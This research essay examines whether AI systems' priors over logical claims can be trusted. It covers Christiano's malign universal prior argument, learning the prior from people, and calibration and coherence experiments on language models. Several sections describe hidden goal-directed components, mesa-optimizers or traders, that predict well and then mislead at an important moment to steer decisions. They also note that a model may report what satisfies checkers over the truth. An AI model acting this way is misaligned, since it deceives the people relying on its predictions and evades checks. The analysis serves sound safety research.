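Relying on a neural network's prior may do more damage to some goals than to others. Developers can reward a network for correct answers only where they can check them. On those questions, a network that reports the truth does no better than one that reports what looks best to the checkers. Reporting what looks best may also be the simpler rule, because it requires a model of the checkers but no knowledge of anything they can't see. An AI whose goal is to increase an account balance can manage with checkable answers, but an AI that is supposed to do what people would want after long reflection,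 as in QACI, depends on answers that nobody can check. If the two compete, the AI with the simpler goal has an advantage.

His other reason is that a poor prior can contain better ones. If a training process searches a wide enough range of programs, some of them will be reasoners that guess better than the process itself, and they may come to make its predictions. Such a reasoner could have goals of its own. Christiano made this argument in 2016 about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction.

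### How agents could take over Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits, such as the output of a camera, by considering every program that could have printed it. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so it counts 1,024 times as much as a program ten bits longer. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. The method drops any program whose output disagrees with the sequence so far, and the weights of the remaining programs give the probability of the next bit. The initial weights are called the *Solomonoff prior* or the *universal prior*.

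If a program of K bits prints the true sequence, the method makes at most K mistakes when it always predicts the next bit with more weight. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because at least that much was on the wrong bit. After m mistakes, at most 2⁻ᵐ is left. The true program is never eliminated and has weight 2⁻ᴷ, so m cannot exceed K. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites a bound of this kind, with K as the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence.

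No computer can carry out Solomonoff prediction in full. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) also points out that the prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. Christiano uses a deliberately bad language, in which a program must repeat every character ten times, to show how one prior can contain a better prior. An explanation that takes 1,000 characters in a sensible language takes 10,000 in the bad one. But if an interpreter for the sensible language takes 2,000 characters to write in the bad language, the interpreter followed by the original explanation takes only 3,000, so the prior gives most of its weight to this indirect route.

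An intelligent agent can also act as a better prior. The argument, which Mark Xu develops in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws. In some of these universes, intelligent life evolves and gains enormous computing power.
2. Some of the inhabitants want to influence other universes. They look for places where someone is using the universal prior to make an important decision.
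3. They work out what a camera in such a place would record, and they print the same bits in their own universe. The program that simulates their universe therefore fits the data.
4. That program may be shorter than one that simulates the real world and locates the camera in it, in which case it has more weight.
5. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, the inhabitants print a false one that pushes the decision their way.

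The fourth step is the hardest to believe. A program that simulates the real world needs laws of physics, starting conditions and directions to the camera. The directions take many bits because, under the Solomonoff prior, the observations could have come from anywhere, including a dust cloud or the inside of a star. The inhabitants care only about observers who make important decisions, so they may need shorter directions. Suppose, using invented figures, that the real world takes 400 bits plus 300 for directions, and the inhabitants' universe takes 420 plus 230. The inhabitants' program is then 50 bits shorter and gets about 10^15 times as much weight. The bound on mistakes doesn't protect against this, because a program that predicts correctly for years and then misleads once causes only one mistake.

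*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a blog post by a former sceptic, explains why the fourth step might hold. The sceptic had thought that if good reasoning gives weight to the possibility of living in a simulation, people should too, so nobody is being attacked. But Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. People know that anything making predictions about their world is part of it, so they aren't surprised when the data come from a robot's camera. Solomonoff induction assigns this a low probability, which gives an advantage to hypotheses in which someone selected the camera for its importance.

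The post's best guess is still that the attack would not work and that the universal prior is not malign in practice. The inhabitants' universe has to be simple and yet produce intelligent life fairly quickly. They must also care a great deal about other universes, have computing power to spare, and perhaps coordinate with rival civilisations that are trying the same thing. Each important moment that passes without interference also counts against them.

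### What would have to hold for a trained network

A trained network is not a weighted collection of all programs, so the argument must also assume that training can produce a component that pursues a goal, and that this component generates the network's predictions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses the term *mesa-optimizer* for a learned component that runs its own search for ways to meet an objective. The paper describes its analysis as speculative and leaves open how likely advanced systems are to contain one. Even a network that makes good plans on request may not satisfy the second assumption, because its guesses about facts may have nothing to do with a plan.

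The component must also use computing power more efficiently than the algorithm around it. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* argues that civilisations inside programs would fail this requirement, because anyone designing a practical predictor would make it favour fast programs, and a program that simulates galaxies before producing useful output is extremely slow. Such civilisations could influence the universal prior, which nobody can compute, but not the predictors people use.

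A commenter replied that an agent can influence a system without simulating all of it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit that without modeling the whole government. The commenter agreed that a predictor that already used its computing power as efficiently as possible could not contain a better one. But the predictors people build are usually less efficient than that, so training might find a more efficient reasoner.

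How heavily a network's design penalises extra computation therefore matters. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* credits Christiano with the observation that networks without *weight sharing* are probably safe from this problem. Each step of computation in such a network needs its own parameters, so a longer chain of reasoning requires learning more of them. This is only partly reassuring about language models, which apply the same parameters to every token they read or write. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) also leaves the question open, noting that the argument relies on an uncomputable limit and that polynomial-time approximations "could still be completely fine".

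Finally, the component has to survive training. In the comments on *Changing my mind*, one participant proposed a version of Solomonoff induction restricted to programs below a fixed length and running time. Its errors have a bound similar to that of the unrestricted version, which the participant took as evidence that it would behave sensibly. Another replied that a program with goals can stay well within the bound by saving its false predictions for when they matter. The reply is right about the bound, which limits the total error but not when the errors occur.

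### Traders that predict badly on purpose

Solomonoff induction has no logical uncertainty, because it is defined as if it could run every program to the end. Christiano's argument about it therefore concerns predictions of observations. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post about thin logical priors raised the same worry about mathematical facts when discussing logical inductors.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm for building a logical inductor includes every efficiently computable trader, so some of its traders may have goals other than profit. The commenter expected such traders to predict badly in certain conditions in order to influence whoever relies on the prices. For example, a trader could build up money over a thousand days by pricing ordinary claims well, then spend it on day 1,001 to raise the price of a sentence S from 0.3 to 0.5. Other traders might bet against it, but their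 funds are limited too, and nobody can prove or refute S in time. An agent choosing between a certain 0.4 and a payoff of 1 if S is true would now take the gamble, and the trader would have changed that decision even if it later lost its money.

This wouldn't violate the logical induction criterion, which tolerates bad prices on any finite number of days. The commenter concluded that people can't fully trust a logical inductor's judgements at finite times, even after it has learned every logical fact they know. They hoped that a prior could at least be made "not actively bad". The comment doesn't construct such a trader or estimate how far one could move the prices, so it doesn't show how serious this gap in the guarantees is.

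### Learning the prior from people

Christiano's proposed remedy for the network's prior is to use a human one. He calls the procedure *learning the prior*, and a closely related name for it is *imitative generalisation*. Suppose D is a set of past questions x with known answers y, and developers want answers to a different set of questions, D*. They look for a body of background assumptions, Z, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

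log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), summed over the examples (x, y) in D.

Prior(Z) is how plausible people find Z before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would give to answer y if they took Z as true. Each judgement concerns one example, so nobody has to read all the data. A network learns to imitate these judgements so that a computer can test many versions of Z. Once the search has found the best version, people use it to answer a random sample of the questions in D*. A network trained on those answers then does the remaining questions. It still has to generalise, but only to questions of the same kind as its training examples, because people have already used their own judgement to go from D to D*.

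The husky example shows how the two parts of the formula trade off. Suppose people give the snow rule a prior probability of 0.001 and the wolf-like rule 0.2. The wolf-like rule then starts ahead by ln 200, or about 5.3, and wins if both rules fit the photographs equally well. But if the snow rule gives each correct label a probability of 0.95 and the wolf-like rule gives it 0.90, the snow rule gains about 0.054 per photograph. Over 100 photographs that adds up to 5.4, so the snow rule narrowly wins. A better Z would include both the fact that huskies are wolf-like dogs and the fact that this collection happens to show them on snow. The procedure works only if the search finds that version.

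A few pages of assumptions could not hold everything a large network learns, so Christiano suggested that Z could be as large as a library, with AI systems helping people to use it. For instance, two models might debate what Z implies about a question, citing only the relevant passages. But Prior(Z) is much harder to judge when Z is that large.

The researchers Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger examined that difficulty. If Z consists of 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the probability that they are all true is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If all 1,000 are rewordings of the same statement, it is 0.99. A person can compare only a few statements at a time, and even complete knowledge of every pair would not determine the probability that all are true. For example, suppose a fair four-sided die is rolled, and A is "1 or 2", B is "1 or 3" and C is "2 or 3".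 Each event has probability 1/2 and each pair occurs together with probability 1/4, but all three never occur together. If C is "1 or 4" instead, those probabilities stay the same, but all three occur together with probability 1/4.

People also can't sort the statements into independent groups. Irving described a series of sentences that starts with huskies and ends with ripe tomatoes, where each sentence is almost the same as the last, so there is no natural place to draw a line. Mathematical statements add another difficulty, because a single false theorem in Z should reduce Z's probability to zero, but the person judging Z may not know that the theorem is false.

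Christiano later became less optimistic about compressing a network's knowledge into a readable text, Z. He came to think that Z would have to look quite a lot like the network's weights to give equally good results, and Irving also thought this was likely. Developers would then have to understand the network itself, which interpretability research already tries to do.

The procedure also leaves rare failures in place. Suppose developers train a model on N human answers and then use it on 10N more questions from the same pool. If the model gives a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N), it has about a 90% chance of giving none during training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterward. Christiano accepted that learning the prior guarantees only good average quality, and that developers would need another method to guard against failures too rare to show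 up in training.

### Modelling what a user believes

Leake proposed the *epistemic state prior* for an AI that predicts what its user would say after long reflection. The prior is meant to describe the user's beliefs about logical as well as empirical claims. Such an AI needs a prior over what the user is like, and Leake feared that malign hypotheses would dominate a prior over programs. The AI could instead prepare for the worst case among the hypotheses it can't rule out, but Leake thought it might then never act, because every action would be unacceptable under some hypothesis.

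The proposal assigns each statement φ a probability B(φ, h), which represents how likely the user thinks φ is after a conversation history h. It treats φ as a written expression, because a user can find one expression more likely than another even when both have the same truth value. A user might give "10,403 is prime" some probability and "1 = 2" none, although both are false. The user states some of these beliefs in the conversation, and the AI infers the rest.

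For this to work, the model of the user must be fairly coherent without being logically omniscient. Leake proposed that it obey a few simple rules exactly, such as treating "A and B" like "B and A", and push the user's other beliefs towards consistency more loosely. Further assumptions would limit the total information in the user's beliefs and how fast they change from one second to the next. Leake hoped these limits could serve the same purpose as a preference for simple hypotheses without involving program length.

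Leake described the mathematics as mostly "pseudomath" and wasn't sure how to combine the assumptions. One version would make beliefs more consistent by considering many sets of inference rules and favouring the simple ones. Leake suspected this might just be a prior over programs in another form, which would bring back the malign hypotheses.

A commenter asked what would happen if the user made a fundamental mistake that wasn't obvious, or predicted badly in some important part of logic. The proposal has no clear answer, since even a perfect model of the user's beliefs would reproduce their mistakes. The commenter also asked whether the prior would fail if the user's statements had little connection to the facts needed to describe the world.

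## Three reasons to think the worry is misplaced

Christiano and Leake set out to replace the prior that ordinary training gives a network. The replacement would be unnecessary if training already produced good judgement, if language models had no beliefs and therefore no prior, or if a capable agent could work out whatever it needed to know.

### Training may already produce good judgement

The training penalty of −ln p, known as the *log loss*, favours accurate probabilities for yes-or-no questions just as it does for digits of π. If sentences of a certain kind continue with "yes" in a fraction q of cases, and a model gives "yes" a probability of p each time, its average loss is

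−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

Average log loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the true frequency. A model that assigns a probability of 70% where the true frequency is 60% has an average loss of 0.696. Assigning 60% would reduce it to 0.673.

Real networks never reach the lowest possible loss, so this doesn't show that they are calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a weaker condition is enough. A predictor is close to calibrated if no smooth correction to its outputs, such as turning every 70% into 60%, would reduce its loss by much. Well-trained networks plausibly meet this condition, because training would already have made such an easy improvement.

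These results concern probabilities for a fixed set of outcomes, such as the next token, but a model can phrase one answer in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is *semantically calibrated* if, among the questions where this share is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

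Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of a certain kind would lower its loss. One such correction is to make every phrasing of the leading answer less likely whenever that answer has a probability of 70%. The rest of their explanation is a conjecture, though they proved weaker versions of some steps. A model writes one token at a time, so it can make the correction only if it can tell at the outset how likely it is to end up at each answer, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right. They therefore expected good calibration from *base models*, which are trained only to predict text, when they answer directly. They had no reason to expect it after reinforcement learning, or when a model reasons in writing and can't predict which answer it will reach.

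The results of more than 650 experiments were largely consistent with this. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on school mathematics, competition mathematics and general knowledge. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. Many models with further training were overconfident. Written reasoning made base models underconfident on the mathematics questions. On school mathematics, for instance, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the replies was lower than its accuracy.

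So training can give a network sound first guesses about mathematics, at least on exercises like these. But the theory doesn't cover the agents that companies deploy, which have had further training and usually reason before they act. The result also covers only the answer a model rates most likely, and Nakkiran and colleagues think calibration across all possible answers is too much to expect in general. A model could therefore pass their test and still give a claim a probability of one in a thousand when one in a million is right.

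More basically, log loss calibrates a model to what people write, whether or not it is true. The text after a solved exercise's question is nearly always the correct answer, so predicting the text amounts to predicting the truth, but the text about an unproven claim records people's opinions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise distinguishes whether someone would say a claim from whether the claim is true. Nakkiran and colleagues also note that models may be miscalibrated on questions about common misconceptions, because these questions don't meet the conditions of their theory.

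In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and most mathematicians agreed for nearly 80 years. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ > 0. If 95% of the earlier texts that took a side had endorsed the conjecture, a network trained on them would have minimised its loss by giving the endorsement a probability of 95%. The same training would have favoured the correct answer on the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians widely believed and which turned out to be true.

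*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to close the gap. The design would rewrite most training text as reports that someone made a claim. It would state as fact only measurements, completed proofs, program runs and the like. The system would then treat "X is true" as a hidden variable that might explain why people wrote X, and estimate its probability. The paper specifies what the rewriting must achieve but does not yet give an algorithm for it.

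Even a perfect version would depend on a prior. If mathematicians would have endorsed Erdős's conjecture just as often had it been true, their endorsements are no evidence either way, and Bayes' theorem leaves the probability at its prior value. Bengio and colleagues accept that a bad prior can mislead their system. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists choosing the prior for such a system as a research problem.

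Researchers can directly test whether training has taught a model to judge mathematical claims or only to repeat expert opinion, by asking it about claims that were settled after its training data ended. The model has learned to judge them if about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely turn out to be true, even where most experts leaned the wrong way. It has learned only what mathematicians believe if its probabilities follow expert opinion and are wrong wherever the experts were.

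### There may be no belief to worry about

A logical prior can be wrong only if the model has a probability for the claim. Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a *credence*. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) defend three claims about the credences that researchers attribute to these models.

Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. A researcher who writes that a model is 75% confident means to describe a state of the model, not the probability of a word. Keeling and Street point out that many of these researchers want models to report their confidence honestly. That goal assumes that having a credence differs from producing a calibrated number, since a model could produce calibrated numbers by imitating a calibrated person.

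Keeling and Street hold that it is "at least plausible, although current evidence is inconclusive" that language models have credences, or degrees of belief. Credences might best explain some abilities, such as navigating a simulated space described in text, but learned patterns in language might explain them too. Probes can predict better than chance from a model's activations whether a statement is true, so the activations contain information about truth. But the underlying state might not be a belief, or might not come in degrees.

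Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that the usual measurements face "non-trivial sceptical concerns". They consider it a distinct possibility that attributions of credence are generally false even if models have credences. When a model states a number, that number is one random draw from the many it could have produced. The frequency of an answer over repeated samples depends on settings the user chooses, above all the *temperature*. Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens more dominant. If a model gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4 at temperature 1, it will say "yes" 69% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 55% of the time at temperature 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all tokens, but they see no established reason why the resulting frequencies should match a credence.

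Token probabilities have a different problem, because they measure how likely a word is to come next rather than how confident the model is in a proposition. Adding up the probabilities of "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" helps a little. Dividing by the total for all affirmative and negative words removes irrelevant words such as "triangle", but it also discards "probably" and "perhaps", which do express attitudes to the claim. Nobody has a principled way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". The probabilities also change when the question is reworded, by an amount that has to be measured.

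If all this is right, the agent with P(S) = 0.3 may not exist. There would then be no hidden probability for training to set wrongly or for anyone to correct.

But the worry about goals doesn't depend on credences in Keeling and Street's sense, which are psychologically real states that help cause behaviour. They contrast this with an older view, common in economics, on which a credence only summarises someone's choices. An agent that reliably prefers a payoff of 1 if S is true over a guaranteed 0.4 acts as if P(S) were above 0.4, whatever happens inside it. If its choices are too inconsistent to summarise this way, it has no prior in this sense either. It still has to act, though, and what it does may then depend on wording.

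Researchers have begun to look for an internal state that does drive choices. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first recorded GPT-4o's confidence in its answers to 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained more often where its earlier confidence had been low, and was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%. They then intervened on a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence cases, and added or subtracted it while the model responded to new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time at the strongest push towards high confidence.

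This is good evidence that something like confidence affects behaviour. But Kumaran and colleagues chose the high- and low-confidence cases by comparing the model's best answer with its option to abstain, so the activations they changed may partly encode a readiness to answer. The questions were also about facts such as who won an award, which a model can answer only from memory.

A similar experiment with mathematical claims would do much to settle the issue. Researchers could offer a model a choice between a guaranteed payoff of 0.4 and a payoff of 1 if a claim S is true. They could then look for an internal signal that stays the same when they reword S and reverses the model's choice when they push the signal past a threshold. Finding such a signal would refute this reply. If they found none and the choice depended on the wording of S, the reply would look correct, but the agent would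 be harder to predict rather than safer.

### An agent can work out what it needs to know

An agent doesn't need to guess at a fact it can establish. It can prove a theorem, run a program or test a plan on small cases. Once it has proved S, it no longer matters whether it initially gave S a probability of 0.3 or 0.5.

Events in 2026 made this argument much stronger. A general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved Erdős's conjecture, even though most mathematicians believed it was true. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it within a day. OpenAI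 had released 706 other significant results in October. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved with AI since September.

Experts had badly underestimated how far computation would reach. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Understanding AI. Anyone who now lists the facts an advanced agent will have to guess may also be underestimating what it will be able to compute.

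An unfinished computation can help too. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a network's immediate guess. Suppose a sketch reduces a conjecture to a lemma. If the lemma has a 90% chance of being true, and the conjecture a 95% chance if the lemma is true and 30% if it is false, the conjecture's probability is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885.

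However, the 90%, 95% and 30% are also guesses by the network, so the sketch replaces one guess with three that may be easier to make.

Some questions have no general method of solution. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops, and a related theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs will eventually do. An agent may still settle many particular cases. But if it runs a program for a billion steps and the program hasn't stopped, it has learned only that the program takes longer than that or never stops. Kurt Gödel also showed that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer can list leaves some statements that can't be proved or disproved from those axioms.

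Other questions have a method that takes too long. A plan with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10^30 versions. A machine that checked 10^18 of them a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all, and one more choice would double the time. A proof can sometimes avoid the search, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would cover infinitely many cases at once, but an agent can't count on finding one before it has to act.

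Even when an agent can find an answer, it has to decide where to look. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He had to judge which approach would work, and nobody could have proved his choice correct beforehand.

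The same judgement can determine whether an agent ever discovers that it is wrong. For example, an agent might choose each day whether to try to prove a conjecture or refute it. Each day's attempt at a proof has a 5% chance of success if the conjecture is true, and each attempt at a refutation has a 50% chance if it is false.

| Initial probability that the conjecture is true | Chance of proving it on day 1 | Chance of refuting it on day 1 |
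|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95% | 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% | 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% |

An agent that wants the best chance of settling a conjecture each day will start by looking for a proof if it is 99% confident that the conjecture is true, and for a refutation if it is 90% confident. Suppose the conjecture is false and the attempts are independent. The agent at 90% has an even chance of finding a refutation on the first day. If it fails, its confidence rises to about 95% and it looks for a proof instead, returning to refutation after 12 failures. Over 30 days, it has an 87.5% chance of learning that the conjecture is false. The agent at 99% becomes slightly less confident each day it fails to find a proof, but it would need 45 failures before it tried a refutation. If it has to decide after 30 days, it will act on a false belief that two days of looking for a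 refutation would probably have corrected. Working out how best to divide its time would also take time, so at some point the agent has to rely on a judgement it hasn't checked.

The recent proofs show that AI can settle many hard questions, but the solvers could choose their problems and didn't have to act on the ones that stayed open. A fairer test would take decisions that agents actually face, vary an agent's initial guess about a fact the decision depends on, and give it increasing amounts of computation before it chooses. Computation replaces the prior if the agent ends up making the same choices whatever its initial guess was, but the prior still affects what the agent does if those choices differ even with the most computation that is practical.

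## Whether a model holds one probability for a claim

Each agent in the examples so far had a single value of P(S). If a model's probability for S changes with the form of the question, no single value can explain what the model does.

Suppose an agent assigns P(S) = 0.7 and P(not S) = 0.6. It considers 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if S is true, and 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if S is false. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $1.30. Exactly one of them will pay, so the agent loses 30 cents whether S is true or false.

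The agent's ordinary choices also depend on how it words the question to itself. Suppose it can choose between a certain payoff of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 if S is true and 0 otherwise. If it asks how likely S is to be true, it answers 0.7, values the gamble at 0.7 and takes it. If it asks how likely S is to be false, it answers 0.6, values the same gamble at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and takes the certain 0.5.

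Full coherence would require logical omniscience, so *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) proposed working with approximations to coherence. But even a limited reasoner can make its probabilities for S and "not S" add up to one, because it can see that exactly one of the two claims is true without computing which.

### Statements and their negations

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, September 2026) ran this check on Jev, a *typed-decision model* built by TypeSafe that answers a question with a probability instead of text, and on Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with public weights.

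Li and colleagues used 160 items, none of them mathematical. A hundred were language-inference problems, in which a premise makes a hypothesis definitely true ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). The other 60 were questions to be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" from passages of biomedical research. Exactly one of three labels fits each item. For every label, Li and colleagues asked in separate requests whether it applies and whether it does not apply, which produced 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. They measured how far the sum of each pair's probabilities was from one, so 0.7 and 0.6 would count as a violation of 0.3.

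Qwen's probability for a claim was measured both from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its first word and from a number it stated. Its written reasoning was switched off, so it answered directly.

| | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average violation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum for a pair (1 if coherent) | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with a violation above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
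| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |

By its token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. The inconsistency was largest for the label "entailment". On average, Qwen gave 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment", which would put the probability of entailment at 0.58. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain 0.4 and a gamble that pays 1 if the label is entailment. It would refuse the gamble if it used 0.11 and take it if it used 0.58.

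A system that always answers close to 0 or 1 has little room to violate the rule, so Li and colleagues checked whether Jev did better only because it was more confident. They compared 253 pairs in which the two systems had given the statement similar probabilities. The average violation was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's token probabilities, the same gap as before. Double negatives such as "not contradiction" did not explain the gap either, because Qwen's violation rose to 0.385 when they left those labels out. Jev's answers vary slightly between identical requests, but that variation would account for a violation of only 0.013.

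Jev is not coherent either. When Li and colleagues asked it about each of an item's three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. It violated the negation rule most when it was unsure. The violation averaged 0.142 when its probability for the statement was within 0.2 of one half, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. That is a bad sign for logical priors, which concern claims the model has not worked out. Qwen's token probabilities, by contrast, were about as incoherent on confident answers as on unsure ones.

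The experiment used only one wording for each negation. Li and colleagues mention another audit of Jev in which rewording a question shifted the answers as much as negating it did, so some of these violations may reflect a general sensitivity to wording. Either way, the model gives several probabilities for one claim, which counts against the idea that it holds a single prior.

### Two readouts of one network

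Qwen's two readouts came from the same weights and nearly the same prompts, but they erred in opposite directions. Qwen leaned towards rejecting both statements in its token probabilities and towards accepting both in its stated numbers. Li and colleagues conclude that part of the incoherence comes from the readout rather than from the model's underlying judgement. The stated numbers were also coarse. All 960 took one of eight values, and 70% were either 0.95 or 0.05.

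Qwen might have one probability for each statement, which both readouts distort, or it might have none, as Keeling and Street thought possible, in which case each way of asking produces its own figure. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, explain that a failed coherence test cannot distinguish these explanations by itself, because the failure could come from incoherent beliefs or from a readout that misreports them. They suggest also checking whether the readout changes when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. If it stays the same and still breaks the rules of probability, the beliefs themselves are probably incoherent.

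Matta and colleagues tried three readouts on another Qwen model, using factual questions, and each failed at least part of the wording check. The third readout, how often the model gave an answer across 16 samples, changed by an average of 16 percentage points when they paraphrased a question.

They also asked two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, and then supplied the answer to the first step, the director's name. Anyone who gets the full question right must also know where that director was born, so confidence should not fall when the name is supplied. Confidence measured by frequency fell on 31% of questions. Chance probably explains some of these drops, because a frequency near 75% has a sampling error of about 11 points with 16 samples.

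Stated probabilities broke the same rule on only 4.9% of questions, mainly because nearly all of them were close to 100% and had no room to fall. On a different test, the stated probabilities for competing answers to a question should have added up to one, but they missed that total by about five on average. A model that was nearly certain of six different answers would miss by that much.

A low violation rate can therefore come from a readout that carries little information. The most useful readout for predicting an agent's behaviour is the one that tracks its choices, and a researcher who measured a different one could mispredict them. Attributing several implicit priors to a model may be more accurate than attributing one. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) does this by treating a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability.

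### How training can produce several probabilities

Some of this incoherence may follow from the log loss itself. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves that it does in a simple case. Suppose half the authors who write about a conjecture assert it and the other half deny it. Those who assert it write 70% of their texts as formal papers and 30% as forum posts, and those who deny it do the reverse. Then 70% of the papers assert the conjecture, and so do 30% of the posts. A network that predicts these texts perfectly will give the conjecture a probability of 0.7 in a context that reads like a paper and 0.3 in one that reads like a forum post. If the network trades at these probabilities, a bettor can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the conjecture is true for 30 cents in the forum context, sell it for 70 cents in the paper context, and keep 40 cents whether or not the conjecture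 is true.

In general, if the two shares are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, the guaranteed profit is ρ. A larger network or more text of the same kind would not remove this profit, because the network's predictions are already perfect. The log loss scores each prediction in its own context and does not compare predictions across contexts.

One could argue that the network has made no mistake, since style is evidence about who wrote a text. Dragonevskiy accepts this but points out that a user's choice of language or format is not evidence about whether the claim is true. Neither is the way an agent phrases its own questions while planning.

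Dragonevskiy then tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, measuring the profit a bookmaker can guarantee when the payouts on all the bets total $1. In the opening example this is 15 cents, from two 50-cent tickets. For a pair of claims it cannot exceed 50 cents. When the questions all used one format, the median profit was at most 2.4 cents for every model, below the 5-cent minimum Dragonevskiy had set in advance for continuing the project. But when the same claim appeared as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English, the average profit ranged from 2 to 15 cents. Dragonevskiy looked for this pattern only after the planned test had failed, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

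The 7-billion-parameter model was coherent about which city is a country's capital, with a median profit of zero. On comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, which it didn't know reliably, the median profit was 43 to 48 cents. The model seems least likely to hold a single probability for claims it doesn't know reliably, where one would be most useful.

Training can reduce the problem. Dragonevskiy trained the smallest model with a penalty for guaranteed profits and a reward for accurate probabilities on known facts. The median profit from negations was 0.15 cents, compared with 28 cents after ordinary training on the same facts, and accuracy on new facts was slightly higher. Without the accuracy reward, the model's probabilities could be coherent but useless or wrong. Some runs ended with a probability of 0.5 for every claim, and others with extreme probabilities that didn't match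 the facts.

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, had earlier argued that suitably trained networks can hold coherent degrees of belief and revise them rationally. The small models they trained on artificial texts were inconsistent at first, but gradually became more coherent with further training on texts the models had generated. This shows that a network can acquire something close to a single set of probabilities, at least in a small artificial world, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

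*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* attributes the initial inconsistency in such models to how they combine texts, which resembles a separate vote on each sentence. Suppose one author accepts both A and B, a second accepts only A and a third accepts only B. Two thirds of them accept A, two thirds accept B and one third accepts "A and B". These shares are coherent as probabilities, but a model that gives the majority answer to each question will affirm A, affirm B and deny "A and B".

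### Whether newer models do better

GPT-5 appears to do much better on negation. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave it 78 questions about which candidate would win various states in the 2020 US presidential election, and repeated this for 553 simulated participants. The sum of its probabilities that Donald Trump and Joe Biden would win a given state differed from one by an average of 0.00004. For human participants in an earlier study, the average difference was 0.248.

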